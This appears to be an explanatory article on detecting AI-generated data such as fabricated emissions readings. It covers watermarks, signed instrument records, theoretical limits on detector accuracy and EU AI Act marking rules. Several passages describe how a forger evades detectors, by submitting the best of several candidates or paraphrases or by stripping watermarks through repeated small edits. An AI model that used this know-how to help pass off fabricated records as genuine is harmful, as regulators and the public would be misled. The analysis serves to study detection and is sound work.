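If the program ran inside Claude's own app, a chart of the false readings could carry a signed record while the readings themselves carried none. Anthropic attaches a Content Credential when Claude produces a supported type of file, such as a PNG, JPEG or SVG image. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free public tool, but it reads only the credential, so it couldn't recognise the same numbers in an unmarked file. If Claude copied the program's output into its reply, the watermark would have little effect because the output would already determine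 the correct digits.

The result could be different if Claude invented the readings digit by digit. After "sulphur dioxide, 09:00:", 201 may be about as plausible as 204, so the watermark can affect which is chosen. In the green-list model, if each of 1,008 hourly readings contained one such choice and 60% of those choices were green, the z-score for those tokens would be above 6. Made-up numbers might therefore carry a stronger watermark than accurately reported ones. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, and the watermark would probably not survive rounding, sorting or any other change to the tokens around each value.

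A provider could close part of the gap by watermarking data files as its app creates them, for example with TAB-DRW, which edits finished tables. But this would also mark genuine readings that a customer had only asked the app to clean, and it wouldn't mark files created by programs that run elsewhere.

Puccetti also considers logging, in which a provider keeps a record of what its models generate. A log wouldn't contain the output of a program run on the employee's computer, but it might contain the program. If the code set a fixed seed for its random number generator, an investigator could rerun it and get exactly the same readings. Such a match would be much stronger evidence than any statistical test in this field, but finding the program would require access to private conversations and some reason to search for it.

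### Signing measurements at the instrument

The reverse approach is to sign real data instead of marking synthetic data. C2PA's specification gives the example of a camera that signs each photograph when taking it. The signed record contains details of the camera and a hash of the photograph, which anyone can later use to check that the photograph hasn't changed.

An emissions monitor could similarly hold a private key in a protected chip and sign each hour's reading together with the time and its serial number. If each record also included the hash of the previous one, nobody could remove an hour from the middle without breaking the chain. The regulator would need only the public key to check the whole series.

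This would catch the employee in the example. The broken monitor would have signed nothing for six weeks, and the employee couldn't make a forecast look like its output without the private key. It wouldn't matter whether the false readings came from Chronos, a diffusion model or a Python program, or whether the employee made them up. An independent time stamp, which C2PA's guidance describes as "proof of existence" at a given time, would also make it harder to fill the gap with backdated records.

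A forger who wants to pass off AI output as real benefits from removing a watermark or AI label, because genuine readings don't have one. Removing a monitor's signature would instead make its record look suspicious once all such monitors sign their data. Until then, honest plants with older equipment would also file unsigned readings.

Ordinary processing complicates the method because converting a concentration to tons, for example, produces a number that the monitor never signed. The plant would have to keep the signed readings and add a signed record of each calculation so that the regulator could repeat it. Substitute values for missing hours would need their own label, like the codes that EPA already requires.

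The main weakness is that a signature protects a reading only after the monitor has produced it. If someone feeds clean air into the sampling tube, the monitor will correctly measure a low concentration and sign it. A wrong calibration setting or a false electrical signal from the sensor would also result in a signed but misleading figure. In each case, the hash matches, the signature is valid and the signer is trusted, but the figure doesn't describe the gas in the chimney.

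In the Colorado case, signatures from the laboratory's instruments could have exposed the consultants' alleged changes to the results, but not any dilution of the samples before they were measured. To detect that, an inspector would have to take separate samples. At a power plant, the inspector would have to test the monitor with a gas of known concentration and compare the monitor's readings with the sulphur in the coal.

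## How reliable any detector can be

A generator can sometimes produce exactly the numbers that a real monitor might have recorded, and then no detector can tell the generated record from a genuine one by the numbers alone. The more the distribution of generated records overlaps with that of genuine ones, the more often this happens and the less reliable any detector can be.

### The basic limit

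The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose 30% of a plant's genuine daily records contain a spike above 300 ppm, but only 10% of generated ones do. If no other event has a larger difference, TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

At a fixed threshold, a detector flags a certain set of possible records. The TPR and FPR are the probabilities that a generated record and a genuine one fall into that set, so they can't differ by more than TV:

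TPR ≤ FPR + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this inequality to find the highest possible AUROC. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. When the FPR is x, the curve can be no higher than x + TV, and it can never go above 1. The sloping limit reaches 1 when x = 1 − TV, so the area is at most

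(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

If the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated records is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 21% of generated records at a 1% false positive rate. Catching 90% at the same rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

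Even the best possible detector may fall far short of these limits. In the spike example, flagging every record without a spike catches 90% of the generated records but also flags 70% of the genuine ones. If spikes are the only difference, the best detector with a 1% FPR flags about one in 70 of the spike-free records at random, which catches 1.3% of the generated records. A detector can get close to the 21% limit only if the difference lies in something that genuine records almost never contain. For example, a generator might put a negative concentration in 20% of its output.

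If half the records are synthetic, even the best possible detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, as *Who Wrote This?* explains. For a TV of 0.2, that is 40%. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means the monitor could never have produced any of the generator's records.

Test results can also set a lower bound on TV. Disjoint-CNN's average TPR of 57.2% at 1% FPR on unfamiliar diffusion generators means TV averaged at least 0.56 in those tests. A detector's failure does not show that TV is low. DIRE caught almost none of the same series, although Disjoint-CNN's results show that many were distinguishable.

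Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models improve. They replaced every token with one of five labels and estimated TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The estimates fell as the model grew. But grouping tokens can hide differences, so the TV of the full text could be much larger and need not fall in the same way. More recent evidence from unedited English text goes against this expectation. In the 2026 test described earlier, the best detectors caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI, with almost no false positives. TV must therefore have been about 0.97 or more, even though the models were far more capable than GPT-2.

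Another objection to the limit is technical. Software computes its "random" numbers from a seed, so with a fixed model and input it can produce only as many different records as there are seeds. A long genuine record would almost never match any of them, so the true TV is nearly 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no practical detector can exploit this without the seed if the random numbers are of cryptographic quality. Many simulation programs use weaker generators, however. An investigator who had the forger's program might be able to try every seed by computer if there were only about four billion.

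### More samples and longer records

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has more than one sample. A single social media post may reveal little about whether a bot wrote it, but hundreds of posts from one account may reveal a lot. If the samples are independent, the TV for a collection of n samples approaches 1 exponentially:

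TV for n samples ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

C is a measure of the difference between the two distributions called the Chernoff information. It is above zero unless they are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is possible whenever there is any difference at all, given enough samples. Up to a constant factor, they put the number needed for an AUROC of A at

n ≈ (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

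where TV is the distance for a single sample. With a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.9, this gives about 230.

Their experiments support the general idea, but some of the gains look too large. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 0.81. One possible explanation is that some passages appeared in both the training and test pairs.

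A series example shows how evidence accumulates. Suppose the genuine noise in a plant's readings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, in some convenient unit, and the generated noise has a standard deviation of 0.95. This is about what the top-k setting did to the first forecast step in the earlier Chronos example, where it cut the variance to 90%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence each generated reading carries on average:

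KL = ln(1/0.95) + 0.95²/2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.0025 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. For independent readings the divergences add up, and Pinsker's inequality, which Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, applies to AI text, puts a cap on TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

For 32 readings, the total KL divergence is 0.081, so TV is at most 0.20. For 1,000 readings, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.13, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1.

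An uninformative cap doesn't prove that detection is easy. In this example, though, we can calculate exactly how easy it is, because the best detector sums the squared noise values and flags a record if the total is too low.

| Readings | Pinsker's cap on TV | Actual TV | Best possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.3% |
| 128 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.75 | 47% |
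| 4,000 | None | 0.98 | 99% |

An investigator who knows the trend and the normal noise level exactly would have a nearly even chance of catching this forgery with six weeks of hourly readings, and would almost certainly catch it with six months of them.

The number of readings a detector needs depends on the shape of the difference as well as its size. Suppose the generator gets the noise right except that it never produces a value more than 2.4 standard deviations from the centre. Genuine noise does so 1.6% of the time, so TV for one reading is only 0.016, less than the 0.025 in the previous example. Yet only 1% of genuine records with 279 readings would contain no such value. A detector that flags every record without one would therefore catch all the forgeries of that length at a 1% false positive rate. The formula from Chakraborty and colleagues would put the number of readings needed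 in the thousands, so it can be far too pessimistic when the generator never produces some of the values found in genuine data.

Detection depends on the total KL divergence between generated and real data over the whole record. If an improved model halves the divergence per reading, an investigator can compensate with a record twice as long. Ganie argues that detection must eventually become impossible because training a language model reduces the KL divergence between its output and human text. An ideal forecasting model that sampled from its full distribution would leave no difference to find, but real models leave some divergence. In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use Pinsker's inequality in the opposite direction for images. They argue that if a model gives generated image regions a higher average log-likelihood than real ones, the two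 must diverge by at least some minimum amount.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in a document depend on each other, and a teacher checking one essay can't ask the student for several. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns against counting the tokens in one document as independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples by adding a term that grows with the size of each group of dependent samples and the strength of the dependence within it.

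Hourly readings depend on one another, because a high value at nine o'clock makes a high value at ten more likely. A thousand readings may therefore contain much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. This dependence can also help the investigator, since a generator may get the noise level right but reproduce the relationship between successive hours badly.

### Why detectors can do worse on longer series

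In theory, a longer series can't make detection harder, because the best possible detector could ignore the extra readings. Yet all three classifiers that Soi and colleagues tested (Disjoint-CNN, InceptionTime and LITE) did worse on longer series from unfamiliar generators. At a 1% false positive rate, the average share of synthetic series that InceptionTime caught fell from 63.3% at 32 steps to 48.9% at 128, and LITE's fell from 63.0% to 43.6%.

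The detector in the noise example knows both distributions, but a trained classifier has to learn the difference from examples and can miss evidence that is in the data. Suppose 128-step series from the training generator, SSSD, contain both a pattern that only SSSD leaves and a slight lack of noise that many generators share. If the pattern alone separates the training examples perfectly, training will do little to teach the classifier to use the lack of noise. The classifier will then do very well on SSSD and badly on other generators. Shorter series might not show the pattern clearly, so a classifier trained on them would have to rely on the lack of noise.

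This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has identified the features the classifiers use. The experiment also doesn't test the theory exactly, because the theory compares a series with a longer version of the same series, whereas a generator may produce better or worse samples at different lengths.

If the explanation is right, training a detector on output from several generators would help more than collecting longer records, because no single generator's pattern would separate all the generated examples from the real ones.

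### Unknown and varied real records

The calculations so far assume that genuine records come from one known distribution. *Who Wrote This?* objects that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different text. AI text also varies with the model, the prompt and later editing. A general-purpose detector therefore has to separate two families of distributions that both keep changing.

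Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for a university that has one essay from each student and no other sample of the student's writing. Suppose a share s of the students write so much like an AI model that the TV between their text and its output is at most d. By the basic limit, the false positive rate for each of these students is at least TPR − d. Even if the detector never flags anyone else by mistake, the average over all students is

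average FPR ≥ s × (TPR − d)

If the writing of 10% of students is within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, the average false positive rate (FPR) is at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit one honest essay, the expected number of false accusations is at least 750. If the university instead caps the FPR at 1% for each student, and the closest student's writing is at a TV of 0.05 from AI text, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland derives a similar limit for groups, in which a group's average FPR is at least the true positive rate minus the TV between the group's pooled writing and AI text.

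The mathematics is sound, but the 10% and the 0.05 are illustrative. Garland considers them plausible partly because seven detectors in a 2023 study wrongly flagged as AI-generated, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. But a detector's mistakes don't prove that the distributions are close, because a better detector might separate them. *Who Wrote This?* cites a later study of graduate admissions test essays in which purpose-built detectors were almost perfect and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

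Results from current detectors also cast doubt on Garland's figures, at least for text written entirely by AI. If a tenth of the 9,687 human texts in the 2026 test had come from writers within 0.05 of AI text, Pangram should have wrongly flagged about 890 texts, but it flagged none. Some groups of writers may still be much closer to AI text than the people in that test.

The same limits apply to measurements. A plant that runs at constant output might be the equivalent of a student who writes like a chatbot, because its readings are as smooth as a forecast. Suppose 5% of plants have records within 0.05 of the generated ones, and a detector catches 57.2% of forgeries. Its FPR, averaged over all plants, must then be at least 2.6%. If the 3,963 units in EPA's analysis each filed four honest reports a year, that would mean more than 400 false alarms annually.

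Variation between records can also limit how much a longer record helps. In the noise example, suppose the noise level of genuine records changes from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around an average of 1, and forged records vary just as much around 0.95. Even an infinitely long record would reveal only its own noise level, and a genuine record might also have a low one. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector based on noise would catch only 9% of the forgeries, compared with 99% with 4,000 readings when the normal level was known exactly.

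In other ways, measurements are quite different from essays:

- **History:** a regulator may have years of trusted readings from the same monitor, so it can learn what is normal for that plant. Garland recommends that universities build up similar writing profiles.
- **Imitation:** the forger can have that history too. A forecasting model that receives eleven months of a plant's readings will produce something much closer to them than to an average plant's readings.
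- **Complexity:** Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a model could match human writing exactly, because people are so diverse. A forger needs to match only one monitor. If its noise really is independent and normally distributed, a few lines of code can reproduce the noise almost perfectly.
- **New evidence:** an inspector can install a second monitor or test the first one with a known gas. *Who Wrote This?* makes a similar suggestion for students, whom a teacher can question about an essay.

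The mathematical results for text therefore also apply to emissions records, but the numerical estimates do not. No published study measures how close generated emissions records are to genuine ones, or how much this varies between plants.

Garland advises measuring false positives directly instead of estimating TV. A regulator would need to collect records known to be genuine from each type of plant, grouped by fuel, monitor and pattern of operation, and run the detector on each group. Even if the detector produced no false positives, each group would need about 300 independent records to rule out an FPR above 1%.

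### What an adversary can change

A forger can make a detector less effective by changing the generated distribution. The simplest way is to try several candidates on the detector, or on a similar one, and submit one that passes. If a detector catches 57.2% of a generator's series and its errors are independent, it will flag every one of five candidates only 6% of the time.

Sadasivan and colleagues measured this effect on text by paraphrasing each passage several times and keeping the version with the best score. The table gives the AUROC for text from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

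| Detector | Original AI text | One paraphrase | Best of five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of DetectGPT | 0.900 | 0.453 | 0.244 |
| OpenAI's larger trained detector | 0.998 | 0.945 | 0.900 |

The trained detector held up much better here, though both detectors are old and the result may not apply to current ones. The method can also overshoot. DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.244 means that it now usually rated AI passages as more human than genuine human texts, so an investigator who suspected this tactic could look for scores that were too human.

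Reducing the difference that one detector uses doesn't necessarily reduce the total variation. A forger who picks the series with the most natural noise might unknowingly pick one with an unnatural daily cycle, so a second detector that the forger can't query might still catch it.

With enough effort, a forger might also reduce the total variation. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) derives a bound on the total variation that remains after repeated rewriting. One part of the bound shrinks with each round of rewriting. Another shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of genuine examples available, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The bound applies to a chosen set of features, so text that matches human writing on those features might still differ on others.

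Keeping a detector private makes it harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to check. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes this dilemma for watermarks, where every yes-or-no answer from a detector gives an adversary some information. It recommends that only the provider run the test. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) offers a proof that, for one watermark design and one kind of query, a batch of answers reveals almost nothing about a secret part of the scheme. Such proofs could make wider access safer, but only for the kinds of access they assume.

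Adversaries can also create false alarms. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a detector that searches a log of everything a language model has written. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's own essay, and the log would then contain a close match. A plant's rival could do the same by having a chatbot repeat the plant's published readings. The date of the log entry would help there, because text generated after the plant filed its report can't be its source.

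### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

A watermark seems to avoid the basic limit because it deliberately makes generated data different from genuine data. This raises TV, but only until someone alters the data. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks, which survive a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which nobody with limited computing power can remove without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

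1. The adversary can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original.
2. The adversary can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead to almost any other good version.

The reasoning is that a request usually has many good answers, and a watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small fraction of them. If the adversary keeps making changes and rejects any that reduce quality, the result will eventually be a more or less random good answer, which is very unlikely to carry the watermark. The adversary doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The final version doesn't have to mean the same as the original, as long as it serves the same purpose equally well.

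Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so the first assumption should become easier to satisfy as models improve. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) disputes this for computer code. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program does exactly what a request specifies, so the adversary can't always tell whether a change has broken the program. The proof therefore doesn't cover every case, but code watermarks may still be removable, since an adversary may need only a program that passes a few tests. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) derives a separate limit that requires neither assumption, for the simpler case where each symbol of the output is corrupted independently.

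A forged emissions record has "quality" if a regulator would believe it. The forger can check the totals and the daily cycle, but not whether the record agrees with documents they have never seen. The second assumption looks easier to satisfy for numbers than for prose, because real readings contain noise, so many slightly different versions would be equally plausible.

Weak watermarks still have many uses despite the theorem. They can help developers keep AI output out of training data or trace an unaltered file, and many people who use AI have no reason to remove them. The theorem doesn't apply to signed measurements, because altering the readings doesn't help a forger create a valid signature.

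### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common synthetic records are. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 records, of which 1% are synthetic, with a detector that has a TPR of 57.2% and an FPR of 1%:

correct flags = 100 × 0.572 = 57

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

share of flags that are correct = 57 / (57 + 99) = 37%

Almost two-thirds of the flagged records are therefore genuine. The detector also misses 43 of the 100 synthetic ones.

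| Share of records that are synthetic | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 98% |

Researchers usually test detectors on collections that are half synthetic, where 98% of this detector's flags would be correct. Nobody knows what share of real emissions reports contain generated readings, but it is probably far below half.

Reducing the FPR would help more than catching more forgeries. A detector that caught all 100 forgeries would still raise 99 false alarms, so only about half its flags would be correct. For 90% of flags to be correct with the TPR unchanged, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.06%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 4,600 independent genuine records with no false alarms, more than most datasets in this field could supply.

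If a badly set threshold raised the false positive rate at a new plant to 3%, only 16% of the flags would be correct.

A detector like this can still be useful for deciding which records to inspect first. An inspector could expect to find about 57 forgeries among the 156 records it flags, compared with one or two among 156 records picked at random.

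## What the law requires to be marked

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its audio, image, video and text output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act doesn't mention time series or tables, so AI-generated sulphur dioxide readings need a mark only if they count as text.

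The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the most detailed official account of what must be marked. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

### Who must mark

The duty falls on the provider of an AI system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU or puts it into service there under their own name. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use the output in the EU, although incidental use they couldn't have foreseen isn't enough. Open-source systems are not exempt.

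Article 50 applies to AI systems, and the European Commission says that releasing an open-source model that isn't a complete system creates no duty to mark its output. Chronos-2 is probably such a model. An EU power company that built it into an in-house forecasting tool could become the provider of that tool and have to mark its forecasts. This is an interpretation, because the Commission's guidelines don't discuss forecasting models.

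The marks, together with the means of detecting them, must meet four requirements:

- **Effective:** they allow people to distinguish the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** they do so accurately under normal conditions, for all the kinds of content the system generates.
- **Robust:** they remain accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** they work across different providers' systems.

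The guidelines don't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. Providers need to meet the requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. "State of the art" means accepted good practice and doesn't necessarily include experimental research. A provider could therefore argue that it doesn't have to adopt a time series watermark such as TimeWak or LVQMark.

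The provider must also offer a way to test for its marks, but it doesn't have to supply a forensic detector that can recognise unmarked output from other generators. Content generated before 2 August doesn't need a mark, so the lack of one in an older file isn't evidence that a person made it.

### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also oversees AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally supervise a start-up that sells a report-writing tool based on OpenAI's model. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain.

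The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

### When numbers count as text

The European Commission's guidelines define text as "discrete symbolic content composed of characters, or numbers arranged in a particular sequence", and require that people can read it and interpret its meaning. A list of hourly readings with times and units seems to fit this definition. An unlabelled list of 1,000 decimals is a less clear case, because someone could read every digit without knowing what the numbers measured. The guidelines don't specify whether the meaning must come from the numbers themselves or can come from their context.

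Genuine measurements don't need a mark, even if an AI-enabled sensor recorded them. The guidelines give smart-meter readings and grid voltage as examples. A model's forecast isn't a recording, so the employee in the power-plant example couldn't rely on this exclusion.

The guidelines also exclude several kinds of generated output:

- short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words and data labels
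- source code, including comments that form an integral part of it
- output that machines exchange and process automatically, without any person seeing it
- output used only within a closed industrial or product-development process, unless it is the final output

A narrow business exemption applies only if the output meets three conditions. First, it must be strictly technical. Second, it must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and user's organisations. Third, it must not be intended for anyone outside the company, and safeguards must prevent foreseeable misuse. A maintenance forecast for a plant's own engineers might qualify, but it wouldn't if it were included in a report to a regulator, because it would leave the company.

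The law also exempts systems that researchers develop and use only for science, along with their output. A university could therefore generate unmarked heart traces for an experiment, but the exemption would end if someone used the traces for another purpose.

The law doesn't require marking when AI corrects grammar, changes a file's format or translates text, but it does when AI summarises. Some providers mark more than the law requires. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* points out that a translation by Claude can carry a watermark even though the guidelines exempt translations.

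### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, is more specific. The European Commission and the AI Board, which advises on the Act, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must prove that their own measures are adequate. Regulators can still find a violation by a company that follows the Code, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

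The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, which makes Chronos-2, isn't on the list.

The Code starts from the premise that no single technique can meet all four requirements, so it generally asks for two.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, images, video, and text in a file that can hold metadata | Required | Required |
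| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | Not required | Required |
| Free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens | Not required | Lawyers disagree |
| Output that can't leave a closed physical product | Enough by itself | Not required |

The news-industry standards body IPTC concludes that C2PA's Content Credentials are the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata.

Law firms disagree about whether very short text needs a watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) states that it doesn't. Gleiss Lutz thinks that it does, but that the watermark can be less reliable. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, so the question affects many one-paragraph summaries.

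The 200-token threshold is low for commentary full of figures. By the earlier green-list estimate, such a text may need 600 tokens or more before its watermark reaches the detection threshold. A provider that had signed the Code would have to watermark a 300-token commentary of this kind, but its detector would probably fail to detect the watermark.

Where feasible, signatories must also keep existing metadata when their systems transform a file, and they must forbid users to remove marks deliberately. Search Engine Journal reports that the Code lists paraphrasing and translation among the ordinary changes a mark should survive. This is hard to achieve for text, since Anthropic warns that either change can leave nothing for its detector to find. The Search Engine Journal article also cites a 2024 experiment in which ETH Zurich researchers learned to remove or forge models' watermarks by querying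 the models. It cost them less than $50 and they succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, though they didn't test Claude's watermark.

### Who can use the detectors

Under the Code, detection must normally be free. According to Freshfields, a provider with fewer than one million monthly users and substantial detection costs may charge someone who makes an unreasonable number of requests. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups must always have free and unlimited access.

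Providers can restrict some text detectors to verified experts, but the two law firms that discuss this describe the scope differently. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) presents the restriction as a response to the lower reliability of text watermarks in general, especially in shorter passages. Gleiss Lutz ties it to less reliable marks, and gives very short texts as the case where the Code permits it. On Gleiss Lutz's reading, a provider would find it harder to justify denying the public a detector that worked well on long documents. The Commission's guidelines also support wider access, because they require providers to make detection available to people who may encounter the content.

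OpenAI will also need a text detector. It announced text watermarks for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU on 5 October, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that an investigator won't have to try each provider in turn. Freshfields lists four ways to do this:

1. a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
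2. a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use
3. a shared detector run by a group of signatories
4. another method that works comparably well

A signpost could also reduce false alarms, because one detector instead of ten would test the content. But removing the signpost would make the watermark harder to find.

### A chatbot prints a 500-row table

If a researcher asks a chatbot for a table of 500 invented patients, with an age, sex, height, weight and blood pressure for each, the chatbot's provider almost certainly has to mark the table. Providers of generative AI systems such as chatbots must mark generated text. The table consists of readable characters and numbers, and its column headings give the numbers a meaning. It is also far longer than the single words and labels that the guidelines exclude as short sequences.

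If the provider follows the Code, the table needs a watermark but no metadata. With five values per row and at least one token per value, it contains at least 2,500 tokens, above the 200-token threshold.

How well the watermark must work is a matter of interpretation. The guidelines require marks to survive common alterations but don't mention sorting the patients or rounding their weights, either of which could damage the watermark. Gleiss Lutz's examples of alterations from the Code are mirroring an image, changing a file's format and taking a screenshot.

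The answer would be different if the researcher had supplied 500 genuine records and asked the chatbot only to arrange them in a table, because the guidelines exempt formatting and output that merely presents existing content. If the chatbot also filled in missing blood pressures, those values would be generated, and a mark on the whole table wouldn't show which values they were.

### A tool exports a generated series as CSV

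Suppose a company sells a tool that generates a year of hourly emissions readings and saves them as a CSV file. The guidelines exclude languages and configuration files that computers interpret or execute, including JSON used for configuration. CSV isn't among the excluded formats, and a table of readings contains no instructions to execute.

Whether a file must be marked depends more on its intended use than on its format. If software sends the file straight to another program to train a model, and nobody looks at it, the machine-to-machine exclusion should apply. If an analyst is meant to open it in a spreadsheet, that exclusion doesn't apply, and the definition of text probably covers the file. A court could still decide that "text" in the Act means language and not measurements, but the guidelines expressly include numbers, and Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise artificial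 content they might rely on.

Choosing a mark is difficult even if the duty applies. The Code requires signed metadata where a format can carry it, but CSV has no standard place for it. A company could keep the signed record in a separate file, though this doesn't fit neatly into either of the Code's two main categories, free-form text and files with metadata.

The other option is to watermark the numbers, but none of the watermarks described earlier obviously suits every generator of time series. The law doesn't require a provider to use a technique that isn't yet on the market, so the company could argue that no established method is available. A regulator might reply that the company could at least attach a signed record, and the guidelines don't settle the question.

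### An AI-written program simulates a trial

A chatbot can instead write a Python program that invents 300 patients, assigns them to two treatments and generates their results. The program itself needs no mark, because the guidelines exclude source code.

If the researcher runs the program on an office computer, the patient records probably need no mark either. The chatbot provider's system didn't output them, and a program that draws random numbers from fixed formulas is unlikely to count as an AI system. A fabricated trial could therefore reach a journal unmarked without any provider breaking Article 50(2).

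The law is less clear if the chatbot runs the program in its own app and displays the 300 records. This could count as simple data processing, which the guidelines exclude if the result isn't specifically AI-generated. The app could also count as an AI agent that has carried out an action and produced synthetic text for a person to read, which the guidelines include. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because the user asked an AI system for invented patients and received them, but the guidelines give no example like this.

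If the chatbot then writes two pages describing the treatment's success, the provider must mark that description, whatever the status of the numbers.

### A PDF report with a chart

Suppose an AI system writes a quarterly emissions report with a chart and returns it as a PDF. The commentary is generated text, and the chart is a generated image if an image generator drew it. A PDF can hold metadata, so a provider following the Code would add a signed record to the file's metadata and also watermark the text and the chart.

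The chart alone might need no mark if ordinary plotting software drew it from genuine readings, because turning numbers into lines looks like simple data processing. But the guidelines treat content that combines human and AI work as synthetic, so the report as a whole would still need a mark. A marked PDF can therefore contain genuine readings.

An employee could also copy a chatbot's commentary into a word processor, add a chart and save the report as a PDF. The chatbot's provider had to mark the commentary, but the employee doesn't have to add a signed record to the PDF. The text watermark should survive if the wording stays the same.

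The power company may have a separate duty to add a visible label. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI professionally to label deepfakes. They must also label generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, which include environmental protection. A report on the company's website could qualify, but one sent only to a regulator probably wouldn't count as published.

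The company doesn't need to label the text if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check isn't enough. The law still requires the provider's hidden marks after a proper review.

### China, California and India

China's rules are at least as broad as the EU's. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other generated information. Services such as chatbots must add a visible notice to their text and include it in files that users export. Providers must also put a hidden label in a file's metadata, but watermarks are only encouraged. The measures don't mention numerical data separately. A line of text at the top of a CSV file might serve as the visible notice, though anyone could delete it.

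The Chinese measures also let a user request content without a visible label. The provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement, and keep records of the request for at least six months. Those records could help an investigator identify someone who had asked for an unlabelled table.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to tables or CSV files. It requires providers with more than one million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in generated content and offer a free detection tool. An amendment in October 2025 set the start date to 2 August 2026. It also requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to offer signed records of origin from 2028, but this doesn't apply to instruments such as emissions monitors.

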